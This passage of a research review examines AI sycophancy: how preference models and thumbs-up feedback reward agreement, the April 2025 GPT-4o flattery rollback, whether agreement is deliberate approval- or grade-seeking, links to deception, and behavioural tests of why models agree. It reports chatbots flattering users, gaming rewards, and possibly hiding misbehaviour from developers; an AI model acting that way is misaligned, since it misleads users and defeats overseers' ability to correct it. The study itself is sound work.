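To see how often public preference models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each of many questions where the user was wrong. The preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others.

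This split helps explain a mixed result from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies deferred less to users' suggested answers and misattributions of poems. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to accept misattributions more often and give more biased feedback on users' arguments. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so pretraining or the worked examples had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues add that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training, but Claude 2's did not.

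Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false view. The amount is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the example with the 50% chatbot, it is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this one changes the trained model least.

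They have not trained a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a preference model chose among finished replies. The correction would also leave the 50% chatbot agreeing half the time, and it requires software that can recognise both a false view and an endorsement of it. That is feasible for "carbon taxes do nothing", but much harder for a question that merely assumes the tax's supporters are rich.

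### Agreement that persists when honesty earns more

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account in which a chatbot may go on agreeing even though honest answers earn more approval. The paper's chatbot chooses between agreeing and being honest, and learns from experience which one people approve of. But it wrongly assumes that the more often one wins approval, the less often the other does. If it believes that agreement wins approval with probability θ, it must also believe that honesty does with probability 1 − θ.

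Let people really approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of honest ones. A chatbot that always agrees sees 60% approval and sets θ to 0.6. It concludes that honesty would win only 40%, and so it never tries it. A chatbot that is always honest sees 80% approval, concludes that agreement would win 20%, and stays honest. In general, the belief that best fits the chatbot's experience is

θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

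where s is the share of the time it agrees, and p_S and p_H are the true approval rates for agreement and honesty. With these numbers, θ exceeds 0.5 whenever the chatbot agrees more than 75% of the time, so any chatbot that starts above that level is trapped. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome when people approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. It isn't enough for honesty to be the more popular of the two.

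If this happened in a real chatbot, its agreement would not be specification gaming, because the feedback rewarded honesty. It would also be an odd case of goal misgeneralisation, because even during training the chatbot would be getting less reward than it could.

The account depends heavily on the assumption of a single scale, which common training methods make doubtful. If GRPO compares several answers and an honest one scores higher, the update directly makes that answer more likely, whatever the chatbot "believes" about approval. The trap is more plausible for a model that almost never produces the honest answer, because GRPO then rarely has one to compare with the others.

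A drift penalty can also keep a chatbot agreeing even if it has no false belief. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a chatbot that starts at 99% agreement and earns 0.5 more reward for each correction still agrees 93% of the time when the penalty weight is 0.25. Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six model families matched their predictions. However, persistent agreement alone doesn't show that a model has confused honesty with disagreement.

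### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

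OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had also changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

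Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback favours agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. That person shares every misconception in the message, whereas an independent rater may not.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the problem. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions came from much the same source as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing the reward's faults.

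OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the company did not intend the result. But if its diagnosis is right, training rewarded the behaviour, and this was specification gaming. The details of the diagnosis are uncertain, since OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements of what each change contributed.

By the same reasoning, any agreement that training rewarded is specification gaming, even if the chatbot knew better or the developer had asked for honesty. Calling an agreement goal misgeneralisation assumes that training did not reward it, so that assumption needs checking for each kind of question. For a chatbot trained with one of the preference models that Shapira and colleagues tested, the assumption would fail on about a third of their questions and hold on the rest.

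### Did the training data include profiles?

Shifts driven by a user's identity might be different. The retired churchgoer's profile contains no opinion to agree with. If nobody rated answers to users with profiles, the feedback could not have directly rewarded slanting answers to suit a profile. Profiles would then be the first situation in which "match the user" and "be accurate" lead to different answers. This would be a much stronger case for goal misgeneralisation.

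Published sources don't establish whether the data included profiles. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, and Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to requests they had written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe who rated the answers in these datasets but don't say whether any profile came with the messages. PRISM, another collection of human feedback, does include profile information. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) describes it as 27,172 conversations with nine facts about each speaker, including age, religion and education. A developer could use or ignore these facts in training.

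Even without a profile, a user's messages can reveal a good deal about them. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge separately whether an answer matched beliefs the user had stated and beliefs the user had only implied. They reported a combined effect because the regression could not reliably separate the two. So the crowdworkers may have rewarded answers that matched beliefs the user had only implied, but the published result can't confirm it.

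Feedback from a live product may also have rewarded agreement. ChatGPT has stored memories about some of the users who press its thumbs-up button, and those users may well like answers that fit their outlook. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. It did not say whether any of the ratings used in training were for answers that drew on memory.

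The most direct evidence comes from Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people, then trained it with GRPO against Skywork, a public preference model. The training requests came in pairs that differed only in the race or gender mentioned, and in every pair the right answer was the same for both groups.

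To compare the answers fairly, the researchers took those written for one group, swapped the demographic words, and scored them as answers to the other group's request, alongside the answers originally written for that request. At the start of training, the two sets of scores were nearly the same. After ordinary training they differed more, because the model had learned to write answers that scored better only when the request named the matching group. Judge models also found that the answers to paired requests had become less consistent in substance and tone. GRPO could not prevent these changes because subtracting the average score removes a bonus that applies to every answer to a request, but keeps any preference for one answer over another.

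In this experiment, training rewarded tailoring to identity even without a profile or a stated opinion. However, Demir and colleagues studied race and gender, and did not test whether the model assumed users held particular views. They also used only one preference model.

Elle's results suggest the opposite. She gave seven older preference models descriptions of demographic groups, in three formats, and tested whether their scores for opinion survey answers moved closer to each group's real opinions. The descriptions had very small effects (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most models matched the groups no better than before. But survey options are short and fixed. A description that has no effect on a model's scores for "agree" and "disagree" might still affect how it compares two long answers that differ in tone and emphasis.

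A preference model may reward tailoring in a kind of case that the human raters never saw. It has then extended their choices in a way they might reject, and the chatbot has learned exactly what the preference model rewarded. By Langosco and colleagues' test, which scores the behaviour with the feedback used in training, the chatbot's failure is specification gaming. The error in generalisation occurred earlier, in the preference model.

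### When the feedback is mixed

Real raters are likely to reward accuracy with some mistaken users and wrongly reward agreement with others. Suppose the user is mistaken in 100 of the toy case's 1,000 training conversations, and raters reward accuracy in 60 of those and agreement in the other 40. "Be accurate" now scores 960 and "match the user" scores 940. The gap is only about 2%, small enough for training to settle on either rule.

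If the chatbot learns to match the user, both labels are partly right. On subjects where the raters rewarded agreement, it is doing what they taught it. Where they rewarded correction, the feedback doesn't explain its agreement, so goal misgeneralisation is the better description, even though the chatbot lost some points for agreeing during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar possibility for real data, where a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons but still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

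It also matters whether the raters' 40 mistakes have anything in common. If they are scattered, no simple rule can exploit them, and collecting more ratings for each answer will remove most of them. If all 40 concern carbon taxes, because the raters share the users' misconception, the rule "agree about carbon taxes and be accurate about everything else" scores the full 1,000, more than either of the other two rules. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another will not expose it.

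A developer could find out how much of the agreement came from the reward by correcting the 40 bad ratings and training again from the same starting model. Any agreement that disappeared would have depended on those ratings, and the rest would need another explanation, such as a habit from pretraining or a rule that the corrected feedback still didn't exclude. In their audit, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the preference data but did not train models on it.

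## What would make sycophancy deliberate

Retraining a chatbot on corrected ratings could show how much of its agreement with mistaken users came from its reward. It would not show whether the chatbot now agrees out of habit or because it expects to gain something, since the same training could have produced either.

Batzner and colleagues object to the word "sycophancy" because it describes calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes human agency and motives. They add that if sycophancy is behaviour meant to win people's approval, researchers ought to ask people how the answers come across. None of the studies they reviewed measured this, and the only one that used crowdworkers had them judge the model's overall performance. Where nobody has measured people's perceptions, Batzner and colleagues recommend plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

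Researchers have since started measuring how sycophantic chatbot replies seem to users, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a tested way to do so. Of the traits it covers, excitement went with positive impressions of the chatbot, but obsequiousness did not. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured users' perceptions alongside changes in their opinions and writing. Perceptions can't reveal a motive, because a calculated reply may seem sincere and a habitual one may seem servile.

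Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) and found that recent work mostly treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's behaviour, regardless of motive. They do the same, because researchers can rarely observe intent directly. This is sensible, but it means "deliberate" needs a separate definition.

Sharma and colleagues' phrase about seeking approval comes partly from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 guest post about AI motives on the blog Cold Takes. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates really want to help, some want only to keep the child happy, and some have plans of their own, but all of them might do equally well in the interview. The candidates who want only to keep the child happy correspond to a "Sycophant" model, which single-mindedly pursues human approval. Cotra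 also reports the sceptics' reply that models may act largely out of habit and that the analogy is too anthropomorphic. A useful definition of deliberate sycophancy has to allow that the sceptics could be right about any particular chatbot.

### Three conditions

Suppose a chatbot tells a user who thinks carbon taxes are useless that they do nothing for emissions. Its sycophancy is deliberate if:

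1. it represents a better answer, such as that emissions usually fall;
2. it represents agreement as a way to get approval or reward;
3. this expectation of approval or reward is what produces the agreement.

None of this requires feelings or consciousness. The better answer to whether there should be a tax would be even-handed.

A chatbot may lack the better answer because it never learned it or because the conversation displaced it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A user's confident claim about carbon taxes might also change what a chatbot represents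 as true. A correct answer in a neutral conversation therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot still represents that answer as true while it is agreeing with someone. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide some evidence that models do retain it. They greatly reduced agreement by disabling a few components, with little loss of factual accuracy.

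The expectation of approval may also be missing. Almost any large language model has been trained on text saying that people enjoy flattery, but sycophancy is deliberate only if the chatbot represents that this particular reply will please the user or earn a good grade.

A chatbot might represent both that the tax works and that the user would rather hear otherwise, yet agree out of habit, without either representation influencing its reply. Asking it for its reasons afterwards doesn't settle whether they did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model secretly picks a number from 1 to 10 and replies only "DONE". If the software uses no randomness up to that point, the model is in the same state in every run. If the software then allows randomness in the final reply, different runs may reveal different numbers, so the model can't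 have chosen them all earlier. A chatbot's statement that it agreed because it wanted the user to like it could be invented in the same way.

It is hard to tell from a reply's wording what produced it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure, with instructions that made it warm, approval-seeking or anxious to avoid conflict. In 57.8% of cases, another model judging only the text identified which of five sets of instructions had been used. From the middle layers onwards, probes separated the three sycophantic states perfectly. But the researchers warn that the probes may be detecting regularities in the text of the situations, and that their labels are not evidence of real motives.

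### Four chatbots with the same wrong answer

Four imagined chatbots all tell the user that carbon taxes do nothing:

- The *persuaded* chatbot took the user's opinion as evidence and now represents the tax as useless.
- The *side-matching* chatbot has a habit of taking the user's side and expects nothing from it.
- The *approval-seeking* chatbot represents the tax as effective but wants this user to be pleased.
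- The *grade-seeking* chatbot also represents the tax as effective, but wants a high grade and expects agreement to earn one.

"Wants" means only that the expected approval or grade drives the choice of answer. The approval-seeking and grade-seeking chatbots are deliberately sycophantic. The persuaded chatbot has no better answer to withhold, and the side-matching chatbot isn't trying to gain anything. The four should behave differently when the situation changes:

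| Chatbot | User will never read the answer | Grader punishes agreement | User's label and stated opinion conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Still says the tax is useless | Still says the tax is useless | Follows the opinion |
| Side-matching | Still agrees | Still agrees | Follows whichever cue triggers the habit |
| Approval-seeking | Has no reason to agree | Still agrees | Follows the opinion |
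| Grade-seeking | Still agrees | Stops agreeing | Follows whichever it expects the grader to reward |

The prediction about the unread answer assumes that someone other than the user grades it. If the only grade is the user's thumbs-up, an answer that nobody reads gets no grade, and the grade-seeking chatbot also loses its reason to agree. Ordinary conversations may have no grader at all, in which case this chatbot must either wrongly believe there is one or act on an expectation left over from training.

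When the grader punishes agreement, the chatbot must know that this happens whether or not the user is right. Otherwise, a chatbot persuaded by the user could reasonably take the punishment as a sign that the user is wrong, and change its mind. A chatbot seeking a high grade would start contradicting even users who are right, which a chatbot that had only become more accurate would not do.

The user must also still want agreement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why with a coding example. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and starts writing in that style, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. We can tell these explanations apart only when the grader and the user want different things.

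The label and the opinion conflict if, for example, the profile reads "environmental campaigner" and the message says that carbon taxes are useless. Only the message makes a claim about the tax, so the persuaded chatbot follows it. It might give the claim extra weight because campaigners don't usually say this. The approval-seeking chatbot also follows the message, since the user's words are the best guide to what would please them. A chatbot that follows the label instead is probably acting out of habit or has odd expectations about its grader. Kimi-K2.5 seemed to follow the label in Fu and colleagues' political experiment, although some of the conflicts there may not have been real.

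Neither the unread answer nor the hostile grader distinguishes a chatbot that has been persuaded from one that matches the user's side. A test in which the user explains that a coin toss put them on the anti-tax side of a debate might. The coin toss is not evidence about emissions, so it shouldn't persuade anyone, but it could still trigger a habit of taking the user's side.

A more serious difficulty is that habits can be conditional. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays once it is outside. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, habit is the more likely explanation. But if it stops, it may just have a more complex habit. Similarly, a chatbot that becomes blunter when nobody will read its answer might be copying how people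 write private notes. One such result is weak evidence of a motive, but several from unfamiliar situations would be stronger evidence.

### Defining intention by what would change the action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of test into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

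In symbols, with U for how good things turn out for the agent, the outcome was intended if

U(action taken) ≤ U(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

and if no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. The second requirement keeps side effects out when an agent acts for several reasons at once.

Suppose the approval-seeking chatbot values the user's approval at 10 and giving an accurate answer at 3, so agreeing is worth 10 and correcting the user is worth 3. If approval were guaranteed, a correction would be worth 13, more than agreeing, so the chatbot intended to win approval. If instead the user were certain to go on thinking the tax is useless, whatever the chatbot said, a correction would still be worth only 3. The user's false belief is therefore a side effect that the chatbot did not intend, like the loss of Alice's car.

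In this sense, a deliberately sycophantic chatbot may not intend to misinform anyone. Ward and colleagues note that the law also has a broader notion of indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects. By that standard, the chatbot would be responsible for the user's false belief if it foresaw that belief.

Researchers can't look up a real chatbot's values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which tests whether an agent acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed. They told GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 said to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help. An equivalent test for sycophancy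 would be to promise the chatbot a thumbs-up for any answer and see whether its answer changes.

Their own counterexample shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The extra sentence probably made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or weigh the potential harm more heavily, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Promising a thumbs-up has the same weakness, because the chatbot might take the promise as a request for frankness.

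Under the behavioural test, almost any system that adapts to its circumstances can also count as having intent. Ward and colleagues show that the test matches their main definition only for an agent that makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 is close enough to such an agent, but admit that it is unclear how well language models fit the description. A chatbot that takes the user's side through a complicated set of habits could therefore pass the test.

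*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets out an older and more demanding definition, Cohen and Levesque's, which describes intention as "choice with commitment". An agent with an intention looks for ways to carry it out, rules out plans that conflict with it and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. A chatbot that intended to win approval would check the user's next message for signs of pleasure and try something else if it found none, so a single sycophantic reply isn't enough to establish that intention.

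### Is deliberate sycophancy deception?

What would make sycophancy deliberate depends on how deception is defined, particularly on whether it requires an aim. Park and colleagues, whose definition Shkolnikov discusses, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals, and sycophancy is one of their examples. *AI Deception* (2025) likewise defines deception by its effects, as signals that cause false beliefs and so lead the receiver to act in the signaller's favour. Such definitions are useful for assessing harm, since a user misled by a side-matching chatbot is no better off if the chatbot had no motive. But they don't explain why the chatbot gave the answer, and *AI Deception* accepts that accounts based on intention are still needed.

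Shkolnikov argues against judging by outcomes with the example of a system that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the system says it will trade shares on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and not tell the user. This looks deceitful, but the system did not choose silence for its effect on anyone.

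Other definitions do require an aim. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Shkolnikov requires an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The approval-seeking chatbot's answer about emissions would not qualify because, on the calculation above, the user's false belief did not help it gain approval.

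The chatbot may, however, intend the user to believe falsely that it shares their view. People generally enjoy agreement more if they think it is sincere. If the user's approval depends on that belief, then by Ward and colleagues' account the chatbot intends to create it as a necessary step towards approval. It is then deceiving the user about its own assessment, even if what they think about carbon taxes is irrelevant to its goal. If the user knows the agreement is insincere and likes it anyway, they have not been deceived.

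Shkolnikov also proposes comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. For example, a model that made an illegal trade can keep its profit by denying it, but a model that made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If the model favours only the falsehood that brings an advantage, the advantage probably contributes to its choice. For a chatbot, researchers could compare a false claim that the user cherishes with one that the user mentions but doesn't care about. They should look at the probabilities the model gives to possible answers as well as the answers it produces, because random sampling can pick a false answer to which the model gave a low probability. In experiments with two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour had no deceptive mechanism behind it, but also found evidence that what the other party knows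 can affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a trigger. A poker player bluffs to influence what the other players think. On this scale, the side-matching chatbot belongs with the opossum, and an approval-seeking chatbot that fakes sincerity belongs with the poker player. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly distinguishes behavioural from strategic deception. Smith and colleagues doubt that sycophancy requires a special detector for strategic deception, since developers can measure the behaviour directly and train against it.

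They also explain why the distinction is hard to draw for chatbots. To infer a belief from an action, an observer needs to know what the agent wants. Food and safety are good guesses for an animal. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are unknown, and in conversation it only produces text, so there may be no separate action to contradict its words. A chatbot could equally well say "Carbon taxes do nothing" because it thinks the tax works and wants approval, or because it thinks the tax is useless and wants to inform.

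Smith and colleagues respond that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it will do. On that reading, the three conditions for deliberate sycophancy are claims about a chatbot's behaviour across many situations. Some philosophers hold instead that a belief requires an internal structure that expresses its content, which would make evidence from inside the network essential.

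### How a disposition arose and how it works

Goal misgeneralisation is a claim about how a disposition arose, while deliberateness concerns how it works now. Either can occur without the other:

| What training rewarded | Agreement works by habit | Agreement works through expected approval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with users who were always right | Misgeneralised rule of matching the user | Misgeneralised goal of pleasing the user |
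| Agreement with mistaken users | Rewarded reflex | Rewarded strategy of pleasing the user |

Suppose every user in training is well informed and pleased by accurate answers, and the chatbot learns the goal of pleasing users. In use, it meets someone who wrongly believes that carbon taxes do nothing. The chatbot represents that the taxes work, but it infers that this user would rather hear otherwise, so it agrees with them. Training never rewarded this answer, so the goal has misgeneralised, and the chatbot pursues it deliberately.

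CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralisation can also occur without clear evidence of an intention. Ward and colleagues point out that the agent kept running when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. By the same reasoning, reaching the wall wasn't a sufficient reason either, since the agent kept going when it could pass through the wall.

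The goal may not come from training. Shkolnikov compares some deceptive models to a person who reads out somebody else's misleading script. If a company uses the system prompt to tell a chatbot to keep customers happy no matter what, the chatbot may agree with a customer in order to please them. It would then meet all three conditions, even though the goal came from the prompt.

The distinction matters when developers try to fix the problem. Penalising agreement with mistaken users should weaken a habit of agreeing, at least in the kinds of conversation that training covers. A chatbot that seeks approval might learn to be accurate, but Cotra warns that it could instead learn to hide its bad behaviour better, and that developers might be unable to tell which had happened.

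### When the choice is the developer's

"Deliberate" can also describe a company's decision to train a chatbot for user satisfaction, knowing that this will make it more agreeable. In that case the people who made the decision have the intention, and the training could produce any of the four imagined chatbots. Conversely, a chatbot could become deliberately sycophantic even if its developer tried to prevent it.

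Internal company documents could also help show whether a developer chose sycophancy, because they could reveal what the company knew, which no test of the chatbot can do. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions to put to companies, including what they have done to assess how excessive agreement affects people's decisions and well-being. Another question on the list is whether internal notes, correspondence or presentations contain any such research on children and other vulnerable users.

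A developer can choose a reward without intending everything it leads to. OpenAI chose to train GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, but its published explanation doesn't show that it foresaw the flattery that followed. If it had expected the flattery and gone ahead anyway, that would have been closer to indirect intent.

Some proposed laws would make intent less important. Ye and colleagues describe a Californian bill, SB 1119, that defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to undermine or impair a user's autonomy, decisions or choices. This definition depends only on the likely effect on the user, so a reply could meet it regardless of the chatbot's or developer's motive. Ye and colleagues criticise the bill for not saying which kinds of reply have that effect.

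## Behavioural tests of why a chatbot agrees

Sometimes a chatbot should change its answer because a user disagrees. Suppose a model has to choose between answers A and B and is 80% sure of A. A user who is right about 70% of such questions says B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the model's new odds on A:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the user saying B if A is true ÷ chance of the user saying B if B is true)

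Here the new odds of A to B are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.71 to 1, which gives A a probability of 63%. The model should become less confident but still answer A. If the user is right 90% of the time, the new odds are 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.44 to 1. The probability of A falls to 31%, and the model should switch to B. The two answers are equally likely when the user is right 80% of the time, because the user is then as reliable as the model.

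The calculation assumes that the user's opinion adds something to what the model already knows. If both rely on the same newspaper article, the opinion adds very little. A user who is right about 70% of questions overall may also do much worse on one where a misconception is common, such as whether carbon taxes reduce emissions. And a user who says B twice has provided only one piece of evidence, so a model that applied the formula twice would wrongly lower its confidence from 80% to 42%. Pulipaka and colleagues found that recent models often gave up a well-supported position when the user merely insisted, which resembles this mistake.

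A model that drops from 80% to 31% in response to the less reliable user's claim has moved too far, but the size of the drop doesn't show why. The model may have overestimated the user's reliability, or it may have agreed in order to please them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change something that matters under only one of them.

### Moving further than the evidence allows

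*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models' answers changed depending on who held an opinion. The models gave probabilities in three kinds of task: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given country. Each model answered with no outside opinion, then with a named stranger's prediction of an outcome, then with the same prediction from the user. The table shows how far the models moved towards the prediction, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A shift of 0.07 takes a probability from 50% to about 52%, and a shift of 1.16 takes it from 50% to 76%.

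| Model | Shift when a stranger holds the view | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift appeared when a stranger held the view, so most of it did not depend on the user holding it. The two small Llama models barely shifted when a stranger held the view but shifted a lot when the user did. Part of the extra shift for users could be reasonable if a user typically knows more about their own situation than a stranger does, but that would not explain why the Llama models barely shifted for strangers.

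Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final probability with the one that Bayes' rule implied from its own earlier estimates. The user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far on the other evidence, but usually reduced it when the model had moved too little, because the push happened to be in the right direction. Averaging the two kinds of case can therefore hide the problem. The Bayesian benchmark is rough because the models' estimates were inconsistent even without an opinion, with a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so the comparison with the stranger better shows what the user adds.

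Most replies don't contain a probability. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, had judge models estimate one from ordinary prose by asking what bet a person who wrote the text would consider fair. They tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, with 32 prompts per claim that ranged from sceptical to convinced. For each claim they fitted a line:

log-odds of the model's expressed belief = constant + slope × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

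The score is 100 times the average slope. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero and GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest among developers' current flagship models. With a slope of 0.28, an otherwise undecided model would go from 35% to 65% as the user's apparent belief rose from 10% to 90%.

Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a sensible model should hardly change its position. The exact scores are less reliable than the differences between models, because every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts written by one language model than on those written by another.

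If models treated users' opinions as evidence, they should give more weight to users who know the subject. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed each model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. A model that weighed evidence carefully would also be unlikely to find a bare assertion more persuasive than an appeal to authority or to what other people thought. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that a bare assertion of the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to others' opinions.

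### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the source much more widely in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* and reached a different conclusion. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult collection that covers many subjects. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend or stranger, a professor, a textbook, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

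The models adopted false claims from every type of source. They followed apparently credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than a friend or stranger. They also followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher (20%, 50% or 90%). Who delivered strong evidence made little difference. When a user passed on a wrong answer and said it came from a tool, it influenced most of the models nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly.

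The researchers then set the two influences against each other in one prompt, where a university professor endorsed one wrong answer and the user endorsed another. They also swapped the two answers so that a difference in plausibility could not decide the result. When the models switched from the correct answer, they chose the more credible source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a wide margin. A simple habit of agreeing with the user would produce the opposite result. Approval-seeking is harder to rule out, because a user who mentions a professor's answer may be open to hearing that the professor is right.

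These findings conflict with the two earlier ones on expertise and authority, and nobody has run the tests side by side. The tests used different models and different cues. "Advanced" is a user's vague description of themselves, whereas a 90% record is a direct measure of how reliable the source is. Models may respond to explicit signs of reliability and largely ignore the subtle ones that users normally give.

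### Changing who will see the answer

A user is both the source of a claim and the audience for the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad separated these roles by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended solely on factual correctness.

The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This could have happened if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and added a choice that earned points only if the user received it. The models identified the recipient correctly and took this into account when it affected their points.

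Either kind of deliberately sycophantic chatbot described earlier should have agreed less in private. One seeking the user's approval had nobody to please, and one seeking a high grade had been told that only the right answer would earn it. The result is evidence against deliberate sycophancy on these questions. It fits a chatbot that the user has persuaded or one with a habit of agreeing, and the sensitivity to track records favours persuasion.

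This is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation. The models answered an exam question with a single letter, which left little room for tactful wording. They may also have processed the statement about the audience without treating it as true. A tendency to agree that developed because users approved of it could persist even when no user will see the answer.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) suggests that the audience matters more when models judge opinions. Models first evaluated users' opinions independently, and most often partly agreed or disagreed. When they replied directly to the users, many of these mixed verdicts became agreement or no clear position. Outright disagreement rarely became agreement, though models tended to soften it. But replying to someone is a different task from evaluating their opinion, so the change may reflect how each model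 interprets the purpose of a reply, as well as who reads it.

### Less sycophancy can mean less learning

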